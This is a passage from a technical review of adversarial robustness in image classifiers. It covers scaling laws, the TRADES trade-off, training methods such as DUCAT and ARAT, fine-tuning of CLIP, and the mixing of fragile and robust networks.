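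Bartoldson and colleagues then concluded that the network behind that record was too big for the amount of data. With the same computation, they trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more pictures. Its robust accuracy was 71.59% and its clean accuracy 93.11%. Another network, trained on 300 million generated pictures and no original photographs, reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. Their largest, the WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% and 93.68%. It trained on 500 million pictures, about one in eight of which was an original. Some pictures were repeats, since the generators had supplied 300 million different ones.

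Across these three networks, clean accuracy changed by only 0.57 points, while robust accuracy changed by 2.12. The biggest improvement since then came from also changing the network's design. The vision transformer that Wu's group published in 2025 makes about a third fewer errors on clean images than the WideResNet-94-16 and is slightly more robust.

### A formula for the robust loss

To predict the effect of further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 when they match. The FID ranged from 1.65 for their best generator to 35.54 for their worst.

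The formula they fitted for the test loss has three terms:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few pictures. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and the other two quantities depend on picture quality:

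B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse pictures raise the floor. They also make B′ smaller, so there is less to gain from having more of them. L is the TRADES loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked pictures, and a straight line fitted to the same experiments converts it to robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The table applies the formula to the WideResNet-94-16, which has 366 million weights, and then to networks and training sets of unlimited size.

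| | WideResNet-94-16 | Unlimited size, same generators | Unlimited size, perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from network size | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from number of pictures | 0.074 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.480 |
| Total | 0.697 | 0.564 | 0.480 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 73.5% | 83.5% | 89.8% |

The first prediction is close to the 73.71% that the network achieved, even though the network was tested with AutoAttack, which lowers accuracy by about a point more than the PGD attack the formula is based on. The last column shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. Reaching it would take unlimited computation and perfect generated pictures. With the generators they had, the limit is closer to 83%.

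Progress towards either limit is very slow. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, and the loss falls most efficiently when the network (N) and the training set (D) grow at roughly the same rate. Each tenfold increase in computation then removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes about 370 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robust accuracy (about 90%, by their estimate) would take around 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect pictures. That is about 700 million times what the WideResNet-94-16 needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

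The evidence that robust accuracy improves slowly is stronger than the evidence for where it levels off. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their data in three ways, which give different predictions for networks far larger than any they trained. For 10^25 operations and one of the best generators, the predicted losses are 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. The straight line relating loss to robust accuracy converts these to about 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic fit has no floor on the loss. Of the two that have one, the second puts the limit on robust accuracy with perfect pictures at about 87% rather than 90%. The straight line is also a source of uncertainty. It gives a robust accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship has to bend somewhere between the losses in the experiments and zero.

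All the experiments used WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with one training recipe, so the limit doesn't apply to robust models in general. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better training algorithms and architectures instead of more scaling. The formula also doesn't predict clean accuracy, so we can't use it to tell whether the accuracy gap would close as models approach the limit.

### Pictures that no longer show their class

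A floor above zero suggests that some attacked pictures can't be classified correctly by any model. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had defeated the WideResNet-94-16. Three members of their research group labelled the attacked versions, then the originals, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, also labelled the attacked versions.

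The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, which was 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average over the whole test is 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly, or 85.31% over the whole test on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the judges and the network chose the same wrong class. In the paper's main example, the attack changed a picture of a horse so that people no longer called it a horse. The other invalid pictures were too confusing to identify.

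| | All 10,000 attacked pictures | The 9,273 valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Invalid pictures make robust models look worse than they are when the standard is 100%. If an attack has turned a horse into a dog, the test still counts "horse" as the right answer and marks "dog" wrong. Removing these pictures reduces the network's shortfall from 26.3 points to 20.5. But they lower people's scores too, so the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

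Even that distance is uncertain. The attack was designed to fool the network, so an attack aimed at people might lower the human figure. Three judges from one research group are also a very small sample, and the agreement between 90.46% and the formula's 89.8% may be partly luck, given how far the other fits differ. Which pictures are invalid also depends on the network under attack, so a list of valid pictures made for one network may be wrong for another. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks made against robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks made against fragile ones.

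Rewarding a model for predicting the original label is risky because a perturbation can change the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit, while robust networks still predicted the original one. Those networks had become insensitive to changes that alter the class. Higher robust accuracy on invalid pictures, which no longer match their original labels, would reflect the same fault.

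None of this explains the loss of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered test pictures, so an attack can't have made their labels wrong. The WideResNet-94-16 misclassifies 632 of them. These count among its 2,629 failures under attack, because an attacker may leave a picture unchanged. A better attack test would change only the count of the other 1,997 failures.

Attacks may also produce invalid pictures during training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step training attack to one test picture of a horse, and the result could be either a horse or a dog. If the same happens to training pictures, the network has to learn them under labels that no longer fit, and enough of them could lower clean accuracy by misplacing the boundary between classes. That would fit the *Robust Alignment* experiment, where clean accuracy rose when the training attacks on pictures near the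 boundary were weaker. Bartoldson and colleagues call their evidence on training pictures preliminary and did not measure how common the problem is or how much it affects clean accuracy.

### Training on a billion web pictures

Training data is easier to expand for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, because the web is full of ordinary-sized photographs with captions. But attacking every one of them during training takes a lot of compute. In AdvXL, Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed by splitting training into two stages. The first and much longer stage uses pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and attacks of only one or two steps. The second uses full-sized pictures and three-step attacks. Web pictures have no class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked picture with its caption, which a separate, fixed text network turns into numbers.

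The table shows how accuracy grew with the size of the network and the training set. B, L and H are vision transformers, from smallest to largest, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| L | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| H | ImageNet | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| L | plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
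| L | the same, trained for longer | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| L | plus LAION-400M, 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| H | plus DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With 77 times the computation, clean accuracy rose by about 10 points and robust accuracy by about 16. The second and fourth rows use the same network and length of training, so they isolate the effect of more varied data. Ten times as many different pictures added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 of robust accuracy. On ImageNet alone, the H network was barely more robust than the L, but with ImageNet-21K its lead grew to 2.2 points, so a larger network needs more data to justify its extra computation. Wang and colleagues saw no levelling off even at the largest scale.

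A final training stage on slightly larger images brought the H network to 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with about a billion weights reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with the same clean accuracy.

Even with more data, the training recipe still traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues varied the second-stage attack on the small B network, a one-step attack gave 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy, and a three-step attack gave 73.0% and 52.5%. Saving compute also lowered both accuracies. The same network trained on full-sized pictures throughout reached 75.5% and 54.5%, but needed four times as much compute. Part of the 7.1-point gap between AdvXL and CoCa, the best fragile model, may therefore come from saving compute. How large a part is unknown, because Wang and colleagues report no fragile network with the same design and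 training pictures.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) includes fragile models for comparison. The researchers worked with CLIP, a kind of model that measures how well a picture fits a piece of text. CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the classes, by choosing the class whose short description fits the picture best. Earlier attempts to make CLIP robust briefly trained the finished fragile model adversarially on ImageNet. To make ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues instead attacked the pictures from the beginning of training, on DataComp-1B.

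They tested the models on ImageNet and 14 other collections, which range from drawings to car models and satellite pictures. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures from each collection. The averages in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet, 4/255 | Clean, average of 15 | Robust, average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (fragile) | 76.6% | 0% | 73.4% | 0% |
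| OpenCLIP (fragile) | 72.8% | – | 70.0% | – |
| TeCoA (CLIP, briefly trained against attacks) | 74.9% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 25.0% |
| FARE (CLIP, briefly trained against attacks) | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP (attacked from the start) | 74.8% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |

TeCoA and FARE lose little accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset they trained on, but a great deal on other datasets. The fragile CLIP they started from averages 72.5%, and a short period of adversarial training lowered that by 16 to 22 points. ΔCLIP comes within 2.2 points of OpenAI's CLIP on average and is ahead of OpenCLIP.

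But this comparison favors ΔCLIP, which is a larger network than the fragile ones and was trained on about three times as many pictures. A fragile network of the same size trained on DataComp-1B would probably beat it by more than OpenAI's CLIP does, and comparing those two would measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The gap also varies widely between datasets. ΔCLIP is 12 points ahead of OpenAI's CLIP on Stanford Cars but 24 points behind on the satellite pictures of EuroSAT, where its clean accuracy is 37.8% and its robust accuracy is 5.0%. OpenCLIP was also trained on different data from OpenAI's, yet it gets 62.3% on the same pictures without attack, so the difference in training data does not by itself explain ΔCLIP's low accuracy.

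A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a fair test. Wang and colleagues connected ΔCLIP to a language model to make a version of LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures. They trained this system either in the ordinary way or against attacks of one of two sizes, then tested it on the VQAv2 question set.

| Training of the combined system | Clean accuracy | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
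|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Against attacks of 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Against attacks of 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

All three systems start from the same robust image network, so their differences in clean accuracy come from the second round of training. Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered clean accuracy by one point, and a budget of 8/255 lowered it by more than five. The first round, which used a billion web images, had seemed to sacrifice almost no clean accuracy, but that comparison was with smaller fragile models. When the systems shared a starting point, adding robustness still lowered clean accuracy.

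### Scale without attacks in training

All these models met attacks during training. It would be much cheaper if large fragile models became robust simply by growing. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models that had trained on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the picture has changed. Averaged over six kinds of change, it followed

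attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

in percentage points. Ten times as many pictures lowered the rate by about 3 points, so going from the smallest collection to the largest, about 18,000 times as many, lowers it from 36% to 23%. Ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4 points. The two effects overlap, because the models with more weights also tended to have more data (the correlation was 0.59).

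The choice of pictures mattered as well as their number. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%. SigLIP models came close but needed about 155 times as much data. Most of the CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of captioned web pictures.

Their results are only weak evidence about robustness in the sense used so far. The six kinds of change were random perturbations, two types of semi-transparent geometric overlay, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. Many are far more visible than a change of eight colour levels, but none involves a search for the change most likely to make a particular model fail. A model can therefore get steadily better at recognising a fox behind a coloured grid and still misclassify the fox after a faint change computed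 from the model's own gradients.

OpenAI trained CLIP, for example, on 400 million captioned pictures, and models of its kind are among the 36. When Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP at 4/255 with full knowledge of its weights, its robust accuracy was 0% on all 15 collections.

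## Can better training methods and architectures close the gap?

More data and computation raise both clean and robust accuracy, but each further point requires more of them than the last. A better training method or network design could achieve the same gains with much less. It is harder to tell when one has worked, though, because most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. If a new method gains two points of one and loses two of the other, the result may only reflect a change in that setting. A real improvement raises one accuracy without lowering the other.

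### TRADES and the trade-off curve

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, the training loss that Bartoldson's group used for its largest networks. They start by splitting the errors a network makes under attack. Some pictures it gets wrong even when nobody alters them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to its decision boundary that a permitted change carries them across. So

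robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the robust WideResNet-94-16, 26.3% is 6.3% plus 20.0%. For the fragile WideResNet-28-10, 100% is 5.2% plus 94.8%.

Mądry's form of adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked pictures as a whole and has no separate control for the two kinds of error. TRADES gives each its own term:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · maximum over δ in Δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

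Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the picture x. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term, which doesn't use the label, measures how far an attack on x can move the network's output. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts.

The TRADES paper illustrates the extremes of the trade-off with a task that has a single input between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the striped classifier as β, the weight on its robustness term, shrinks to zero, and the constant one as β grows.

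The change is gradual on photographs. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

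The trade-off gets steadily worse as β increases. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, the model gains about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses. Between 3 and 5, it gains less than half a point. The rate also depends on the task and the data. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With the generated images that Pang's group used, raising β from 3 to 6 added almost no robustness.

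TRADES also seemed to improve on the existing tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the published network from Mądry's group. Rice and colleagues found that stopping Mądry's method early removes most of that lead in robustness. The lasting contribution of TRADES is β, which adjusts the balance between the two accuracies and so produces a curve that later methods can try to improve on.

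### Changing the training target

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2025) identifies a flaw in penalties like the second term of TRADES. A network can shrink the difference between its two outputs by worsening its response to the original picture instead of improving its response to the attacked one. The paper calls the resulting clash with the classification loss a gradient conflict. Its method, ARAT, uses an asymmetric penalty that treats the response to the original as a fixed target and moves only the response to the attacked picture towards it, through a small additional network called a predictor.

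ARAT also changes batch normalisation, a common kind of layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their average and spread over the current batch. Attacked and unaltered pictures produce different averages, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither, and ARAT keeps separate statistics for each. Waseda and colleagues report better results than existing methods in various settings. Both changes remove a possible source of harm without altering the balance between the two aims, so they could in principle shift the whole curve. However, a deployed classifier has no information about whether a picture has been attacked, so it can't choose its statistics on that basis.

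Yanyun Wang and Li Liu worked on three other methods, all of which relax adversarial training's requirements for attacked pictures. They train the network so that its scores change smoothly between the original picture and the attacked version. Their training program takes the picture halfway between the two and adds a penalty unless its scores are also halfway. If the "cat" score is 6 on the original and 2 on the attacked picture, it should be 4 on the halfway picture. They chose this approach because they had concluded that training had made networks too insensitive to changes in hard pictures.

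In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues use weaker attacks on training pictures near the decision boundary, because full-strength attacks on those pictures lowered clean accuracy without adding robustness. They also make two randomly altered copies of each training picture (shifted or mirrored, for example), attack both, and blend the attacked copies into one. They train the network so that its output on this blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two copies before the attack.

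*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third method, which gives attacked pictures their own classes. All three papers report the same results for the unmodified training methods, so their gains are directly comparable. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first on clean pictures and then under AutoAttack. MART is related to TRADES but treats misclassified pictures separately. Consistency training trains the model to give similar outputs on attacked versions of two altered copies of the same picture.

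| Starting method | Unmodified | Smooth change | Robust Alignment | Extra classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 88.81 / 58.61 |
| TRADES | 79.67 / 47.62 | 80.02 / 47.47 | – | 77.74 / 48.17 |
| MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 75.44 / 47.03 | 79.70 / 47.50 | 80.65 / 50.18 |
| Consistency | 83.42 / 47.72 | 84.12 / 48.98 | – | 89.51 / 57.18 |

With Mądry's method and with consistency training, smooth change raises both accuracies, which shifts the curve slightly. With TRADES and MART, it raises one accuracy and lowers the other, so those results could be different points on much the same curve. Robust Alignment raises both accuracies by about a percentage point on this network. On a WideResNet-28-10, it raises robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%, but the change in clean accuracy, from 87.49% to 87.54%, is smaller than the variation between training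 runs.

The tests of smooth change and Robust Alignment used standard attacks, including AutoAttack, but no attacks designed for either method. This is a minor concern because both methods only add terms to the training loss. The trained network is ordinary, with nothing in it that would obviously make an attack miss existing adversarial examples.

The gains are smaller when the starting point is stronger. ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages a network's weights during training, reaches 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18. Wang and Liu report 82.63% and 51.00% after adding smooth change. The later *Robust Alignment* paper lists their method at 82.27% and 50.75% on the same network, only 0.18 and 0.03 percentage points above ReBAT. Robust Alignment reaches 82.76% and 51.65%.

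Several years of such refinements have still improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with ReBAT, smooth change and CutMix, which mixes training pictures, has 87.57% clean accuracy and 55.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A straight line between the two TRADES networks of this design, at β = 1 and β = 6, would give about 51% robust accuracy at that clean accuracy, and those networks were tested with a weaker attack. Most of the improvement comes from ReBAT and CutMix, which reach 86.66% and 55.64% without smooth change. But Zhang and colleagues measured 95.29% clean accuracy for a fragile WideResNet-34-10, which is 7.7 points higher than the best of these robust networks.

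### An extra class for attacked pictures

The reported gains from extra classes are far larger than the others. If they are right, changing one layer and the labels closes much of the gap.

Wang and colleagues noticed that four different training methods fail on largely the same pictures. For more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, an attack fooled either all four networks or none of them. They conclude that requiring the same label for a picture and its attacked version is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". During training, an unaltered cat picture is labeled mostly "cat" with a smaller share of "dummy cat", and an attacked cat picture gets the reverse. At test time, a simple rule outside the network turns every "dummy cat" answer into "cat".

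The mixed labels are essential. When Wang and colleagues gave unaltered pictures only the original classes and attacked pictures only the dummy ones, the network's accuracy was extremely high on clean pictures and under a ten-step PGD attack, but it collapsed under AutoAttack because the network had learned to recognise the training attack. With mixed labels, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.61%, nearly 12 points above Mądry's method.

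*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains why that figure is probably much too high. Standard attacks, including AutoAttack, look for a change that makes any wrong class score higher than the right one. Suppose an unaltered image of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". The easiest way to succeed is to raise "dummy cat" slightly above "cat". The attack then stops and counts a success, but the rule outside the network turns the answer back into "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to raise "dog" above both. Standard attacks don't aim for this, so their results are poor evidence of how hard it is.

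Wang and colleagues think it helps to keep the conversion rule outside the network, because this makes a real attack harder. Under the usual threat model, though, the attacker knows the whole system, and a rule this simple is easy to include in an attack.

The clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so the rise from 82.92% to 88.81% is real. On CIFAR-100 the rise is larger, from 56.56% to 70.71%, with almost no change in robust accuracy under AutoAttack (25.02% and 25.20%). But it is easy to raise clean accuracy by giving up robustness. In the β table, a ResNet-18 with 88.8% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of about 39%. If an adapted attack brings DUCAT's CIFAR-10 network down to about that level, the extra classes have not improved the trade-off. The weak result with TRADES, where clean accuracy fell by almost two points, is another reason for doubt.

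### Network design and changes after training

Changing the network often improves accuracy more than changing the training method. In the *Robust Alignment* experiments, replacing the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 while keeping Mądry's training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 87.49% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 50.96%. Both gains are several times larger than those from Robust Alignment itself. Fragile networks already reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 and have little room for a similar rise, so a better robust network also narrows the gap.

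On ImageNet, the design of the first few layers also affects robustness. A vision transformer normally turns each patch of the picture, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers in a single step. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, starts similarly, but with smaller patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a short series of small overlapping filters. Together with changes to the training recipe, the stem made the networks more robust, especially against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which they had not been trained against. The largest ConvNeXt reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% under AutoAttack. These networks improve on earlier robust ones, but the largest ConvNeXt's clean accuracy is still 14 points below that of the best fragile model.

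MeanSparse, the post-training change that tops Bunzel's ranking, modifies the signals that pass between layers. For each channel (the output of one filter), it records the average and standard deviation over the training pictures. When the network runs, MeanSparse replaces any value within a set number of standard deviations of the average with the average itself, and leaves all other values unchanged. For example, if a channel has an average of 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, a value of 2.07 becomes 2.0 and a value of 2.6 stays as it is. A wider threshold blocks more of an attacker's small changes but eventually lowers clean accuracy.

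This mechanism also explains why AutoAttack overestimated MeanSparse's robustness. Inside the threshold, small changes to the input don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Since the stronger attack on RobustBench erased the apparent gains, there is no good evidence that MeanSparse moves the trade-off curve.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Fine-tuning a finished fragile model against attacks is much cheaper than attacking its pictures from the start, but TeCoA and FARE cost CLIP much of its accuracy outside ImageNet. TeCoA trains CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures to match each one with the name of its class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, argue that this fits the model too closely to ImageNet's categories and distorts its response to everything else.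 FARE uses no labels. It requires the tuned model to give an attacked picture nearly the same internal description as the original CLIP gives the unaltered picture, which in symbols means keeping

‖F_original(x) − F_tuned(x + δ)‖²

small. Wang and colleagues keep a term of this form and add captions: the attacked picture must match its own caption better than the most similar caption of another picture in the batch. They report higher robust accuracy than TeCoA and FARE on classification, captioning and questions about pictures, but their headline results allow changes of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

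FARE also makes CLIP worse at finding captions. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP finds a correct caption for 86.0% of the pictures, but only 78.3% after fine-tuning with FARE. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% with a method called R-Adapt.

They first asked which parts of a fine-tuned model make it robust. Starting from the input side, they replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP one after another with the corresponding layers from FARE and attacked each hybrid with AutoAttack at 4/255. On Caltech256, a collection of photos of everyday objects, ordinary CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, raised it to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention block as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

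Those later layers did affect accuracy on Flowers102, a collection that FARE had not trained on. Clean and robust accuracy both declined there as Nie and colleagues replaced more of the network. So some of the clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning seems to bring no robustness outside the training collection. Replacing the early layers also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet, though it raised robust accuracy.

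FARE's embedding layer responds more to broad shapes than ordinary CLIP's does, and less to fine detail, where much of an adversarial change usually lies. The output of its first attention block barely depends on the picture. Nie and colleagues compared the block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random pictures. The average similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in ordinary CLIP, on a scale where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction.

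R-Adapt imitates both changes while keeping all of CLIP's weights frozen. It blurs each picture slightly before the first layer and adds the same fixed signal to the first block for every picture. The signal can come from running a white image through ordinary CLIP, which needs no training, or from an existing robust model. A third version optimises the signal on about 2,000 attacked pictures, whereas FARE uses 1.28 million. Across 16 classification datasets, Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt beats FARE on both measures, by an average of 10.8 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 points in robust accuracy.

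*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* also limits what robust training may change, but it selects individual weights from across the network. Wang and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and found that 5% of its weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82% and robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%. Removing a random 5% lowered clean accuracy only to 81.83% and robust accuracy to 39.48%. The selected weights matter for ordinary classification, but they matter more for robustness. Among the pictures the network still classified correctly without an attack, the share it also classified correctly under attack fell from 51% to 12%. Training only such weights gave higher robust accuracy on this network than training all its weights. It also gave 3.0 points more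 clean accuracy than LoRA, a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

The two studies disagree about which parts of a model make it robust. One points to the first layers, and the other to weights chosen by their gradients across the attention and feed-forward layers. They also start from different models, and both may be partly right. The very high figures for early layers need some caution. Complete FARE models did far worse on average in the ΔCLIP tests at the same budget, so 80.7% on Caltech256 doesn't show how robust these models are in general. The budget of 4/255 is also small, at four colour levels. Blurring helps against fine patterns, but an attacker who knows about the blur can use coarser ones that pass through it, and a larger budget makes this easier.

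## Can a fragile model be kept and protected instead?

R-Adapt freezes CLIP's weights but still changes the signals inside the network. Other defences leave the fragile model unchanged and add a robust network that shares in the decision, a program that cleans each picture first, or a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. The fragile model already has high clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy on its own is still about 0%, so the added part has to provide all the protection.

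### Mixing two networks

The simplest mixture runs a fragile and a robust network on the same picture and averages their class probabilities. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, use the formula

mixed probability of class i = (1 − w) · Fᵢ + w · Rᵢ

where Fᵢ comes from the fragile network, Rᵢ comes from the robust one, and w is the weight on the robust network.

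Suppose the robust network's answer is y. The most an attacker can do with the fragile network is to make it certain of some other class i, so that Fᵢ is 1 and F_y is 0. The mixture still answers y if w · R_y is larger than (1 − w) + w · Rᵢ, or

R_y − Rᵢ > (1 − w) / w

The robust network's margin is the probability it assigns to its top class minus the probability it assigns to the runner-up. If w is 0.5, the margin would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. If w is 0.6, it has to be more than 0.67, and if w is 0.9, only more than 0.11. This condition assumes nothing about the fragile network, so it holds against any attack on the pair, provided the robust network keeps that margin under every permitted change.

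The formula needs probabilities rather than raw scores because raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacker might push the fragile network's scores high enough to outweigh the robust network. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits the harm the fragile network can do.

Here is an example with two classes, cat and dog, and w = 0.6. All three pictures show a cat.

| Picture | "Cat", fragile network | "Cat", robust network | "Cat", mixture | Answer |
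|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.576 | cat |
| Attacked, large margin | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.544 | cat |
| Attacked, small margin | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.454 | dog |

On the first picture the robust network is wrong with a margin of 0.4, and the fragile network's correct answer outweighs it. On the second the robust network is right with a margin of 0.8, which is enough to outweigh the fragile network's wrong answer. On the third the robust network is also right, but its margin of 0.5 is too small to do the same. Raising w to 0.9 would make the combined answer right on the third picture but wrong on the first.

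Mixing therefore helps only if the robust network has larger margins when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on unaltered pictures. Bai and colleagues measured this for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The robust network's average margin was 0.774 on pictures it classified correctly under AutoAttack and 0.434 on unaltered pictures it got wrong. The medians were further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. The fragile network's average margin was 0.982 when it was right on unaltered pictures and 0.986 when it was wrong under AutoAttack, so its confidence is almost useless for telling whether an attack has succeeded.

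The mixture behaved as expected from the margins. Near w = 0.5, its accuracy under PGD rose quickly from almost zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of what the robust network achieves alone. As w increased further, clean accuracy fell only slowly.

Bai and colleagues also mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks from the ends of the TRADES curve, one with β = 0 (ordinary training) and one with β = 6. With one setting of w, the mixture reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was about four points higher than that of the single TRADES network with β = 1, which had similar robustness, but the mixture uses twice the computation. A later test tried to account for the extra computation by training a TRADES network as large as the pair. This network did no better than the smaller one, though the training schedule may not have suited its size.

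### A different weight for each picture

A fixed w is a compromise, because the fragile network should get more weight on ordinary pictures and less on attacked ones. Adaptive smoothing adds a third network, the mixing network, which uses the other two networks' internal signals to set w for each picture. It is a modified detector of adversarial examples that adjusts w instead of flagging attacks. Bai and colleagues train it on unaltered and attacked pictures while keeping the two classifiers frozen.

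They prove that an ideal mixing network exists if no altered picture could have come from two different originals. The mixture would then have at least the clean accuracy of the fragile network and the robust accuracy of the robust one. As with the nearest-class rule from Yang's group, the proof shows only that such a network exists. The ideal w depends on whether the fragile network's answer is correct, which nobody knows when the picture arrives.

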